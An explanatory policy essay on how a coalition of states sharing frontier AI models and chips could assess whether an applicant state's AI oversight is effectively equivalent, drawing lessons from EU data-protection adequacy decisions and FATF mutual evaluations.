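# Judging whether an applicant state's AI oversight is equivalent to a coalition's own

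## What the coalition has to judge

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would have states work together in a closed group. The members might train the most capable models in a joint project, or train separately and share the models and the specialised chips that training needs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches one version, a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs. Such a coalition will eventually receive an application from another state. Much of the risk of admitting that state depends on who inside its borders could then copy a model or train a more dangerous one, and whether anybody with authority would notice.

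The coalition has to decide whether the applicant's AI oversight restrains anyone in practice. The applicant may have an AI law, a funded regulator and a rule that frontier developers must keep a safety framework, but these might not change what developers do. Frontier developers are companies or state bodies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. A safety framework is a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them.

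### Rules, powers and their use

The applicant's oversight regime consists of its law, its regulator and its safety framework duty, and the coalition has to judge all three. Any of them can exist as a rule that nobody has the power to enforce, or as a power that nobody uses.

A rule is a written duty, for example that a developer must test a model before release. A power is the authority to make the developer comply, along with the staff and money to exercise it. Officials with such powers can demand the test results, enter a data centre or stop a release. Use is what officials have done with those powers. A statute may require developers to test but give no one the right to see the results. Or the regulator may have that right but never use it, perhaps because a minister intervenes whenever the country's leading AI company is involved.

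| | Rule | Power | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI law | The text places duties on frontier developers | The law attaches penalties and names a body to impose them | Authorities have applied the law to a particular developer |
| Regulator | A statute creates the body and sets its remit | The body has the authority, staff and budget to demand documents, inspect and give orders | The body has made demands, inspected and given orders |
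| Safety framework duty | Developers must write a framework and follow it | Someone outside the company can read the framework, check it and reject it | A developer has changed or delayed a model because of it |

The right-hand column is the hardest to interpret. A regulator that has never fined anyone may be neglecting its job, may be only eight months old, or may oversee two cautious companies that fix problems after a phone call.

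There is some evidence that states tend to fill in the table's left-hand columns first. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written for the World Internet Conference by a group from Chinese research institutions and the conference itself, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most of the countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Public information mostly shows what a government has set up, so it is easier to tell from it that an arrangement is missing than that an existing one doesn't work. The shortfall in practice could well be larger than these figures suggest.

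### Why judge the state and not each company

A working regime in the applicant state would cover companies that start up after the coalition's review and keep watch over existing ones. The coalition could ignore the regime and examine the companies one at a time, which might be manageable for a state with a single frontier developer. But its approvals would not cover new companies, and somebody would still have to watch the approved ones between examinations.

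*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for judging states. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions and leave firms and individual AI projects to national authorities. The IAIO would check whether a state had written the international standards into its statutes and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues also expect it to check whether the state's system achieves a defined set of outcomes. This idea comes from the Financial Action Task Force, whose mutual evaluations send experts from several states to assess another state's controls on money laundering. The certificate would therefore in principle cover all three columns of the table. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack write that a state can fail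 because its regulations are too lax or because it does not enforce them.

Governments would keep some freedom in how they meet the standards. The EU's test of essential equivalence for foreign data protection law similarly asks for the same level of protection but lets the means differ. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of rules, built on three kinds of licence. The first would cover models that take more than about 10^24 floating point operations to train (the count of arithmetic steps, a rough measure of a model's scale). The second would cover firms that train with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 top-grade chips. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms, so the third licence would help enforce the other two.

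The first of those numbers, 10^24 operations, was soon out of date. A year later Belfield gave 10^26 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2×10^25. Trager and colleagues had foreseen that the figure would need adjusting. An applicant that wrote it into a statute with no way to revise it would now be licensing models well behind the frontier, leaving its regulator less time for the most advanced ones. A coalition that compared only the wording of the two laws would miss this problem.

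### How certification would get its force

The IAIO would have no police, and its certificates would matter because member states would restrict trade with states that lacked them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They would also export specialised chips and other inputs only to certified jurisdictions, though certification would not always be enough to allow a sale.

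Trager and colleagues also consider a stronger version, in which a state must put these restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort that each government would rather leave to others. If every member's law already contains the ban, whoever wants to spare the offender must make the effort instead. They admit that this version would be harder to launch. It might also unravel if a few large markets left, because the remaining members would have less reason to keep their own bans.

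To support the trade link, they cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects. The study's title, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, is also a reason for caution.

The export half of the scheme looks easier to enforce than the import half, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but cannot easily tell which AI system helped to design a product or write a piece of software. Trager and colleagues concede that controls on software would need further development. Chip production is also highly concentrated. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies, while the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He uses this concentration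 to support a separate proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its frontier AI regulation.

### Domestic regulators instead of international inspectors

Trager and colleagues would have domestic regulators, rather than an international inspectorate, deal with AI firms, mostly to protect secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which many people think of first as a model for governing AI internationally, sends inspectors to nuclear facilities to check them against what the state has declared. An inspector who sees enough of a frontier developer's work to judge its safety will probably also see algorithms, data methods and training settings that rivals would like to have. States with less advanced nuclear industries are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. Governments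 that host frontier developers know this history and would be unlikely to let a comparable AI inspectorate in.

They have other objections to the nuclear model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. The AI equivalent would exempt the states with the strongest AI industries, which most need watching. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, whose process is slow and highly political. A domestic regulator can act on a breach much faster and already has legal authority over the companies and universities that do most AI development.

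Under this arrangement, everyone else must trust a regulator who answers to the same government that may want its AI industry to win. Hans Blix, when he headed the IAEA, illustrated the problem of self-inspection by saying that people would put less faith in a lift's inspection sign if it said the owner of the house had carried out the inspection. Trager and colleagues propose certification, in which outsiders inspect the regulator rather than the developers. Whether that is enough depends on how much the outsiders can see, and a government that protects its developers' secrets will also be tempted to withhold its regulator's files.

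Under the proposal, a smaller state that cannot afford a technical agency could instead ask the IAIO to monitor its firms directly, and impose penalties itself. A coalition could accept such a state, provided the IAIO's findings reliably led to penalties there.

### Where the proposal stops short

Trager and colleagues restrict their scheme to civilian AI, which they define as all AI except systems that a state itself directs for sensitive work such as defence or espionage. They chose this limit in 2023 because they expected military arms control to be slow and private companies did most frontier development. But the exclusion leaves military and intelligence laboratories outside the certificate, so a state could move its riskiest training run into a defence ministry and remain certified.

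A coalition would have trouble drawing the same line, because the models and chips it shares could end up in those laboratories and the definition might exclude its own joint project. It would have to ask who oversees state developers in the applicant country, since a regulator with authority only over companies would provide at most part of the oversight needed. Existing assessments are little help, as the World Internet Conference also left military AI out of its study of 24 countries.

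Secrecy also makes standards harder to set. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same amount of computing, so whoever sets a computing threshold needs to know roughly how efficient the best algorithms are. The developers who know have reasons not to tell. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's procedures for handling national intelligence, with non-disclosure agreements and briefings for a very small number of staff, though they doubt that this would fully solve the problem. They also discuss "club" arrangements like the coalition, in which a group of aligned states sets its own standards. A club can start sooner, and its members will share information more willingly, but states outside it are less likely to regard its standards as legitimate or to follow them.

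### What entry unlocks, and two ways to be wrong

A new member might receive access to the coalition's models, a share of its computing power, a vote, or some mixture of these, and some are easier to take back than others. The coalition can switch off access through an online service in minutes, but once a member holds a copy of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, the coalition can never be sure of recovering them. Running a model takes far less computing power than creating it, as Trager and colleagues note, so a leaked copy is useful to many people who could never have built the original. Chips are an intermediate case because the coalition can refuse further shipments, but the member keeps the chips it has already received.

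A vote is a different kind of benefit because it gives the new member a say over the standard. Trager and colleagues list weighted voting (by the size of the economy, for instance), permanent board seats for some states, and decision by consensus, which in practice tends to favour the powerful. Under any of these, a member with ineffective oversight has an interest in keeping the test lenient, both for the next applicant and for its own review.

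The coalition can make two mistakes. It can admit a state whose oversight is ineffective, which lets models and chips flow to unrestrained developers while the other members become less vigilant because they believe someone is supervising those developers. It can also reject a state whose oversight works but looks unfamiliar. The coalition then loses a capable partner, its standards become harder to defend as fair, and the rejected state has a reason to take its developers into another grouping.

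Wrongly admitting a state and wrongly excluding one are both hard to detect. The coalition may discover that a member's oversight is empty only after an accident or a theft. A wrongly excluded state never gets the chance to show that its system would have worked, so the coalition may go on thinking it chose well. How to weigh the two mistakes depends on what new members receive. If they get a copy of the model weights, a mistaken admission is close to irreversible and a demanding test makes sense. If they get supervised access that the coalition can cut off, the case for turning away a doubtful applicant is much weaker.

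Making a test stricter trades one mistake for the other only if the test measures the right thing. A test based on whether the applicant has an agency and a licensing law like the members' own can make both mistakes more likely at once. A government that wants the chips but dislikes the restraint can copy an organisation chart fairly easily. A state that spreads AI oversight across its financial, medical and product safety regulators might appear to have no AI regulator at all. Trager and colleagues think a single central agency will probably work better, but they describe this as an open debate and don't try to settle it.

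### What existing AI groupings ask of entrants

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began as a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Belfield, writing in September 2024, lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the EU's AI Office among its founders. He reports that the EU had by then passed its AI Act, while frontier AI bills in the United States and the United Kingdom were still proposals. A binding frontier AI law therefore cannot have been a condition of founding membership, though this doesn't show how the network would treat a new applicant.

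The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, is larger and newer. Twenty-nine countries became founding members by signing its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the organization had 38 founding members and that China hoped more countries would join (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*,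 2026).

None of these accounts mentions any examination of a signatory's own AI law or regulator. Eight new members signed in the 15 days after the ceremony, which also left little time for one. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that the Chinese official Ma Zhaoxu had described membership as open to any willing government when the organisation was still a proposal. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of communications authorities in the former Soviet region, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's aims. A more cautious coalition would want a test before granting that kind of access.

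There is no sign that either grouping tests an entrant's domestic oversight, although the agreement's membership clause or the network's admission rules could contain such a test. The World Internet Conference did compare national regimes, but it warned readers not to treat the result as a ranking of the countries assessed or as grounds for excluding the others. The coalition has to look outside AI for a working example of governments judging one another's rules and basing a decision on that judgment.

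## How the EU judges other countries' data protection law

The European Union has had a procedure for judging other countries' data protection law since 1995. EU law restricts the export of personal data because a company could otherwise escape European privacy rules by processing the data abroad. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift this restriction for a whole country with an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects personal data well enough. Saluste (2021), in *Adequacy decisions*, illustrates the benefit with two example firms. When EU law changed in 2018, a firm that collects data from around 500 companies had to renegotiate all 500 contracts because it was based in a country without a decision, while a firm in a country with one had to renegotiate none.

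### Essential equivalence

Adequacy decisions now rest on Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires an "adequate level of protection". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had already defined that phrase under the previous law in October 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems (C-362/14). The foreign country must in fact ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, through its domestic law or its international commitments (paragraph 73). It may use different means from the EU's, but they must prove effective in practice (paragraph 74), so even a country that copies the GDPR word for word can fail if nobody applies the law.

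Article 45(2), which GDPR.eu's *Art. 45 GDPR Transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision* reproduces, requires the Commission to consider the country's laws (including those on defence and national security), how the authorities implement them, and whether individuals can enforce their rights in court. The Commission must also consider the country's international commitments and whether it has an independent supervisory authority that functions effectively and has adequate enforcement powers.

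The most detailed guide to applying these criteria is the Article 29 Working Party's *Adequacy Referential (updated)* (2017). The Working Party was a committee of the EU's national data protection authorities, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced. The Working Party held that any meaningful analysis must cover both the content of the rules and the means of making them effective. For the content, it lists nine core principles, such as using data only for compatible purposes and keeping it no longer than necessary. It also treats some European rules as optional, so a country can pass without a right to data portability (taking one's data from one service to another), although having one counts in its favour.

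For enforcement, the Article 29 Working Party expects the following:

- One or more independent authorities monitor and enforce the law, and they neither seek nor accept instructions.
- The authority has the powers it needs, and assessors also consider its staff and budget.
- The authority can open investigations on its own initiative.
- The system produces a good level of compliance. Dissuasive sanctions can play an important role here, as can direct checks by authorities, auditors or independent officials.
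- Organisations that handle data must be able to demonstrate to the authority that they comply.
- Individuals have redress: someone independent investigates their complaints, and they can obtain compensation without prohibitive cost.

Most of these items concern rules and powers. The Commission must also verify regularly that the rules work in practice, but the Working Party sets no measure for this, such as a minimum number of investigations or a minimum budget. The Commission makes a single finding of adequacy, whereas the Financial Action Task Force grades a country's laws and its results separately.

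The Working Party adds four guarantees for when police or intelligence agencies want access to the data. The agencies must act under clear and accessible rules, the access must be necessary and proportionate, someone independent must oversee it, and individuals must have an effective remedy. Trager and colleagues left these agencies, which have caused most of the problems in data protection, out of their proposed certification for civilian AI.

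### The procedure, step by step

The European Commission describes the process in four steps: proposal, opinion, approval by member states and adoption. The full process also includes negotiations beforehand and reviews and court cases afterward.

1. The foreign government typically approaches the Commission, which chooses the countries it will negotiate with. In a 2017 policy paper it listed four criteria: commercial relations, the volume of personal data flowing from the EU, the country's role as a privacy model for its region, and the overall political relationship.
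2. The Commission examines the country's law, sometimes with the help of an academic study, and negotiates over what has to improve.
3. The EDPB gives an opinion, which three national experts help to prepare. The Commission has to give the board enough documentation for it to reach its own assessment, but the opinion does not bind the Commission.
4. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft.
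5. The Commission adopts the decision, which binds every member state. A decision can cover one sector only, as in Canada, where it applies to commercial organisations.
6. The Commission monitors the country continuously and reviews the decision at least every four years. The Working Party recommended an early first review for any new decision.
7. If protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must suspend, amend or repeal the decision as far as necessary, without retroactive effect. It also consults the other government about a remedy. In urgent cases it can act immediately.
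8. Opponents can go to court. A national data protection authority that finds a complaint well founded must be able to bring it before a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Some challengers instead ask the EU's General Court, one level below, to annul the decision directly.

Reviews have been slower than this suggests. Saluste found no sign that the Commission had reviewed any country between 1995 and 2018. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* dates the first report on the 11 older decisions to January 2024, when the oldest was more than 20 years old. The Commission was supposed to review its January 2019 decision on Japan after two years, but it published the report in April 2023. The report on South Korea came out in July 2026, four years and seven months after the decision. Some of the checking will have happened well before publication, but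 outsiders could not see the results until then.

### Three arrangements with the United States

The Commission adopted Safe Harbor, the first general arrangement for the United States, in 2000, and the Court of Justice struck it down in the Schrems judgment of 2015. The judges noted that the Commission had made no finding on whether US rules limited what intelligence agencies could do with Europeans' data. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, took effect in July 2016, and the Court struck it down in July 2020 in a second case involving Schrems. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the Court struck down both arrangements because US surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

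The Commission had twice found a country's data protection adequate when, in the Court's view, it was not. The first decision stood for 15 years and the second for four.

On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. American companies join it by making public commitments, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce, and more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026. The framework therefore combines a judgment about the state with a list of individual participants. President Biden had issued Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 to answer the Court's objections about surveillance. The order limits the collection of foreigners' data and sets up a complaints mechanism, which the US oversight board PCLOB describes in its reports. A complaint goes first to the civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National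 Intelligence. A new Justice Department body, the Data Protection Review Court, can then review that officer's decision.

The Commission carried out its first review a year later. It collected views from campaigners, trade associations, data protection authorities and US agencies, and a delegation that included EDPB representatives met American officials in July 2024. The Commission concluded that the US authorities had put the framework's component parts in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. This finding is mostly about whether those parts exist. There was little use of them to examine, because even by May 2026 only two complaints had reached the review court, as *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reports. So few complaints could mean that agencies respect the limits, or that people have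 no way of knowing when an agency has read their messages.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the General Court to annul the third decision. He also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, but he sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October.

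*Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the notice of appeal, lists four grounds. Latombe argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent enough. He also disputes the General Court's view that the text creating a tribunal need only contain sufficient safeguards, whatever its formal status. His other two grounds concern bulk collection of data without prior authorisation, and the president's power to secretly update the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk. The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, when *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on it.

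The argument about the text's formal status also applies to AI, since a government can create an AI regulator by executive order. If the Court sides with Latombe, the EU will treat such a body as weaker than one the legislature created, even if the written safeguards are identical.

### When an oversight body loses its members or its independence

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) checks whether US intelligence agencies respect privacy. The executive order behind the framework encouraged the board to review the complaints mechanism every year, so it was one of the few bodies outside the agencies that could tell Europeans whether the US was keeping its promises.

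The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It had four members in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed all but Beth Williams, a Republican. In May a district judge ruled the removals unlawful (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling. The dispute was still before the appeals court in November 2026, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026).

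The board still publishes reports. In September 2025 it released a staff review which found that the intelligence agencies had sufficient internal processes to comply with the executive order (PCLOB, 2025), and Williams endorsed it in full. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board issues such papers under rules it adopted in October 2024, while it still had a quorum. The staff may well be right about the agencies, but the Commission cannot put the same weight on a favourable report when the only member left to approve it is the one the president did not remove.

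Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, argued in Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025) that Europeans who no longer see the board as independent will also question the impartiality of the Data Protection Review Court. The Commission's only published review of the US arrangement dates from October 2024, three months before the removals.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the FTC's commissioners without cause. A month later the chair of the EDPB pointed out to the European Commission that its 2023 decision explicitly refers to the old protection against dismissal, and asked it to assess closely whether the ruling affects the decision (Talus 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). Schrems's organisation, noyb, counts 259 places where the decision relies on the FTC (*US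 Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*) and has called for an orderly withdrawal.

At the IAPP Europe Congress 2026, a privacy conference, officials from both sides said the framework was safe, Duball reports. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce argued that the FTC keeps its full authority over the companies' commitments and that most complaints end long before they reach it. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said its assessment was continuing and that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government surveillance. Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, also reject the claim that the ruling brings down the complaints mechanism.

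Greenstein's answer is about the FTC's powers, which nobody claims have shrunk. Article 45(2) also requires independence, and a commissioner whom the president can dismiss at will has a strong reason to follow the president's instructions. The critics seem to have the better case about the FTC on the wording of the test. Yet nearly four months after Talus wrote, the Commission had neither suspended the decision nor published a conclusion. Because the Commission negotiated the arrangement and defends it in court, it is unlikely to declare that the arrangement has failed.

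### Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and Brazil

Japan's law differed from the EU's in several respects, and the two sides negotiated supplementary rules to cover some of the gaps. Japan's regulator made these rules binding for personal data arriving from the EU and left the general law for other data unchanged. In an opinion of 5 December 2018, the EDPB raised several issues for Japan and the Commission to address, including what happens when Japanese companies pass European data on to a third country. The Commission adopted the decision on 23 January 2019 despite the EDPB's concerns.

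The Commission never issued a refusal to Australia, although people often describe the case as one. The Working Party found Australian law inadequate in 2001 and listed what should change. No adequacy decision followed, and neither side reported publicly on any further talks. The Working Party endorsed Australia's protection of airline passenger records in 2004 and Monaco's general law in 2012, but the Commission didn't adopt an adequacy decision in either case. Saluste could find no explanation for this. A country in that position doesn't learn whether it failed the test or the Commission had some other reason for not adopting a decision.

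The Commission adopted its UK decisions on 28 June 2021, prolonged them on 24 June 2025 and renewed them on 19 December 2025. The extension and renewal imply that the decisions had an end date, which most adequacy decisions lack. A decision with an end date lapses if the Commission does nothing, whereas the US decision continues unless the Commission or a court stops it. The Commission's most recent new decision on a country was for Brazil, on 26 January 2026.

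### Opaque criteria, unevenly applied

Saluste compared the opinions on Australia, New Zealand and Japan and found no consistent method in them. The inconsistency is clearest in how they treat data sent on from the approved country to a third country.

| | Australia | New Zealand | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the EU's advisory body | 2001: not adequate | 2011: adequate | 2018: several issues still to address |
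| Passing data on to a third country | The relevant protection did not extend to non-Australians | The law had no specific provision, but the advisers expected few such transfers | The advisers asked the Commission to monitor Japan's practice |
| What the Commission did | Adopted no decision | Found New Zealand adequate | Found Japan adequate |

The Working Party excused the gap in New Zealand's law partly because the country is small and far from Europe. It reasoned that in a country of about 4.3 million people, news of bad practice spreads quickly and businesses must avoid alienating customers. Saluste calls this argument rather arbitrary, since data flows need not depend on population. The opinion on New Zealand also drew on an academic report and local case law, while the one on Australia shows no sign of either. The Working Party credited New Zealand with following the OECD's privacy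 guidelines, although Australia's privacy principles came from the same guidelines. Saluste does not conclude that either verdict was wrong, which would take a full analysis of both countries' laws.

Outsiders cannot easily check the Commission's assessment, because only the advisory opinion and the final decision are public, not the academic studies. The Commission also does not have to explain why it departs from an opinion.

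The Commission has been fairly open that it considers trade and the overall political relationship when choosing negotiating partners. Both are in its 2017 criteria, which were meant to decide which countries to talk to, not which ones pass. That is a defensible way to use limited staff. But a country that never gets talks is as badly off as one that fails, and Saluste regards the selection as discriminatory for that reason. She thinks other members of the World Trade Organization could challenge it under the agreement on trade in services, although the EU could plead the agreement's exceptions. An AI coalition that restricts trade with outsiders should expect similar complaints, and published criteria would make them easier to answer.

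The reasoning about New Zealand also has some merit. A gap in the rules on sending European data on to other countries does little harm if hardly any is sent. The coalition should be slower to accept this kind of argument, because one small state with one data centre could leak a complete copy of a model.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The coalition could adopt most of the Working Party's enforcement list unchanged. Investigations that a regulator opens on its own initiative would matter even more than in data protection, where people sometimes notice a misuse of their data and complain. When a frontier developer skips a dangerous-capability test, there is usually no victim yet, so a regulator that waits for complaints would not find out. For the same reason, the EU's emphasis on individual redress is poorly suited to AI oversight, and protected reporting by the developer's staff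 would be a closer substitute.

A coalition could extend the restriction on passing data to third countries to chips and model weights, requiring a new member to pass them on only to recipients under equivalent rules. It would then have to check how safe these transfers were in practice, which Saluste found the Commission had not done for data.

The US cases also show that an outside assessor can ask about intelligence agencies and get an answer. The United States changed its surveillance rules by executive order, largely to satisfy a foreign court. Access to a joint AI project might give the coalition similar leverage over an applicant's military laboratories, though the applicant would probably guard those more closely.

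Japan's approach would suit some applicants, which could adopt strict rules for models and chips that come from the coalition without changing their general AI law. Such rules would protect what the coalition shares but would not cover a dangerous model that a domestic company trains on its own hardware. A coalition worried about both risks could therefore accept them only as an interim step.

An AI coalition would lack two things that the EU relies on. The first is a shared law to compare an applicant's law with. The Commission measures foreign systems against the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state, and against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Members of an AI coalition would probably start with different laws, and some might have no binding law on frontier developers. "Essentially equivalent" means little until the members have written down what an applicant's regime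 must be equivalent to, and they would find it hard to defend a standard that some of them fail themselves.

The second is a court that can overrule the political decision. The Court of Justice struck down both Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield after the Commission had approved them, in cases that began with one private citizen. A coalition would have no such court unless its members created one by treaty, and governments that share sensitive technology would be reluctant to let outsiders litigate over it. Losing an adequacy decision also does less harm than losing coalition membership would, because companies can still transfer data under standard contract clauses or by other legal routes. The coalition could similarly limit the harm by keeping supervised online access open to a state that no longer qualifies for more.

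The EU's July 2023 decision on the US was still awaiting a final judgment 40 months later. A coalition with a court could face the same delay, and a ruling that slow would come too late if the coalition had handed over model weights at the start.

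## How the Financial Action Task Force rates laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to those standards and let experts from other governments assess how well they meet them.

The Financial Action Task Force's assessments, called mutual evaluations, rate a country's laws and institutions separately from what they achieve. Unlike the European Commission's single finding of adequacy, these ratings can show that a country has given its bank supervisors every power they need but that supervision is still poor.

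### Two sets of ratings

FATF (2022) explains both sets of ratings in its *Methodology*, the manual that assessors follow. Technical compliance is the extent to which the country has the laws, institutions and powers that FATF's 40 Recommendations require. For each Recommendation, assessors check the country against a list of criteria and consider how much each criterion matters there. One serious gap can justify the lowest rating even if the country meets the other criteria.

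Effectiveness is the extent to which the country achieves 11 Immediate Outcomes, the results FATF expects from a working system. Two of these are that investigators properly use financial intelligence and that courts punish money launderers. Assessors form an overall judgement on each outcome instead of working through a checklist.

| | Technical compliance: shortcomings in laws and institutions | Effectiveness: how far the country achieves the outcome |
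|---|---|---|
| Highest | Compliant: none | High: to a very large extent, with minor improvements needed |
| Second | Largely compliant: only minor ones | Substantial: to a large extent, with moderate improvements needed |
| Third | Partially compliant: moderate ones | Moderate: to some extent, with major improvements needed |
| Lowest | Non-compliant: major ones | Low: hardly or not at all, with fundamental improvements needed |

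Technical compliance corresponds roughly to the rules and powers a coalition would look for in an applicant's AI oversight, and effectiveness corresponds roughly to how the applicant uses those powers. FATF considers the two equally important. It expects a country with poor laws to get poor results, and assessors who find otherwise must justify their conclusion in detail. They also must not assume that good laws produce good results.

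The assessed country has to prove its case on both its laws and their results. If it doesn't supply evidence that its system works, the assessors must conclude that the system is ineffective. A coalition would need the same rule for AI, because otherwise a government could withhold its regulator's files as secret and still have its oversight presumed effective.

### How assessors rate supervision

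The third Immediate Outcome concerns the supervision of banks, other financial institutions and firms that deal in virtual assets such as cryptocurrency. In the February 2024 edition of the manual, which FATF has since amended, assessors have to answer six core questions:

1. How well do licensing and similar controls keep criminals from owning or running these firms?
2. How well do supervisors understand the risks in each sector and firm, and help the firms to understand them?
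3. How well do the firms understand their own risks?
4. How well do the firms apply the required measures, such as checking who their customers are and reporting suspicious transactions?
5. How well do supervisors monitor whether the firms comply?
6. To what extent has supervision, including training and sanctions, demonstrably improved compliance over time?

The last question is the most demanding because the supervisor has to show that its actions changed how firms behave. A long list of fines would not be enough. FATF warns assessors that a lot of activity does not always bring a country closer to the outcome.

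FATF suggests data for assessors to request, though none of it is compulsory. Assessors might ask supervisors for the number of licence applications they rejected and why, their internal manuals, and figures showing whether they inspect risky firms more often. They might also ask for records of the breaches supervisors found, the sanctions that followed, and cases in which a sanction led a firm to improve. Firms can supply their internal risk assessments and data on the suspicious transactions they reported. Assessors also look at the supervisors' staff, training and independence, mainly to explain why a country does well or badly.

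Assessors interview supervisors and firms, but they do not have to examine any firm's operations in depth. Assessors of an AI regulator could likewise do much of their work without seeing a developer's model weights or training methods, which would ease the worry about foreign inspectors learning trade secrets. They would still need to see some of the regulator's inspection reports, which may also contain trade secrets.

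The assessors give equal weight to the supervisors' work and the firms' conduct when they decide a rating. Poor conduct by firms suggests poor supervision, unless gaps in the law explain it. The assessors have no formula for combining the six answers. They decide how much each matters given the country's risks, explain that weighting in their report, and choose the rating that fits best. A country with several weaknesses can still get a high rating if the weaknesses are unimportant or it makes up for them elsewhere.

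### An evaluation from start to finish

The process takes more than a year, according to *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide by the Institute for Financial Integrity, a training company. First, government agencies prepare written evidence, and the government supplies its own assessment of the country's money laundering risks. Assessors start from this self-assessment but must review it critically. If they and the government cannot agree on the main risks, they explain the disagreement in their report and rely on their own view.

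FATF's procedures for the current round call for both reviewers and assessors. Before visiting a country, the assessors consult it about which risks to examine most closely, which FATF calls scoping. They must rate all 11 outcomes, but they can spend less time on low-risk areas. They also classify each financial or business sector as highly, moderately or less important. In a country with large banks and hardly any casinos, weak supervision of casinos would have little effect on the country's ratings.

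Assessors review the laws largely from documents. To judge effectiveness, they spend about two weeks in the country interviewing officials and firms. In Belgium's latest evaluation, the visit took place in January and February 2025, according to FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025). The end of the visit is the cut-off for new laws. Assessors may mention a bill that is about to pass, but it cannot affect a rating.

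After the visit, the assessors draft their report and propose ratings, and the reviewers check the draft. Delegates of the member governments then debate and adopt the report at the Plenary. *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 October 2025* (FATF, 2025) records that delegates had adopted the Belgian report and that a global review for quality and consistency would follow before publication. The report appeared on 16 December, about ten months after the visit to Belgium.

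Until the Plenary meets, the assessors can revise their proposed ratings if the country produces better evidence or a reviewer finds a mistake. The Plenary adopts the report, so governments, not the assessors, make the final decision. The quality review that follows would presumably send a report back if it found a serious error.

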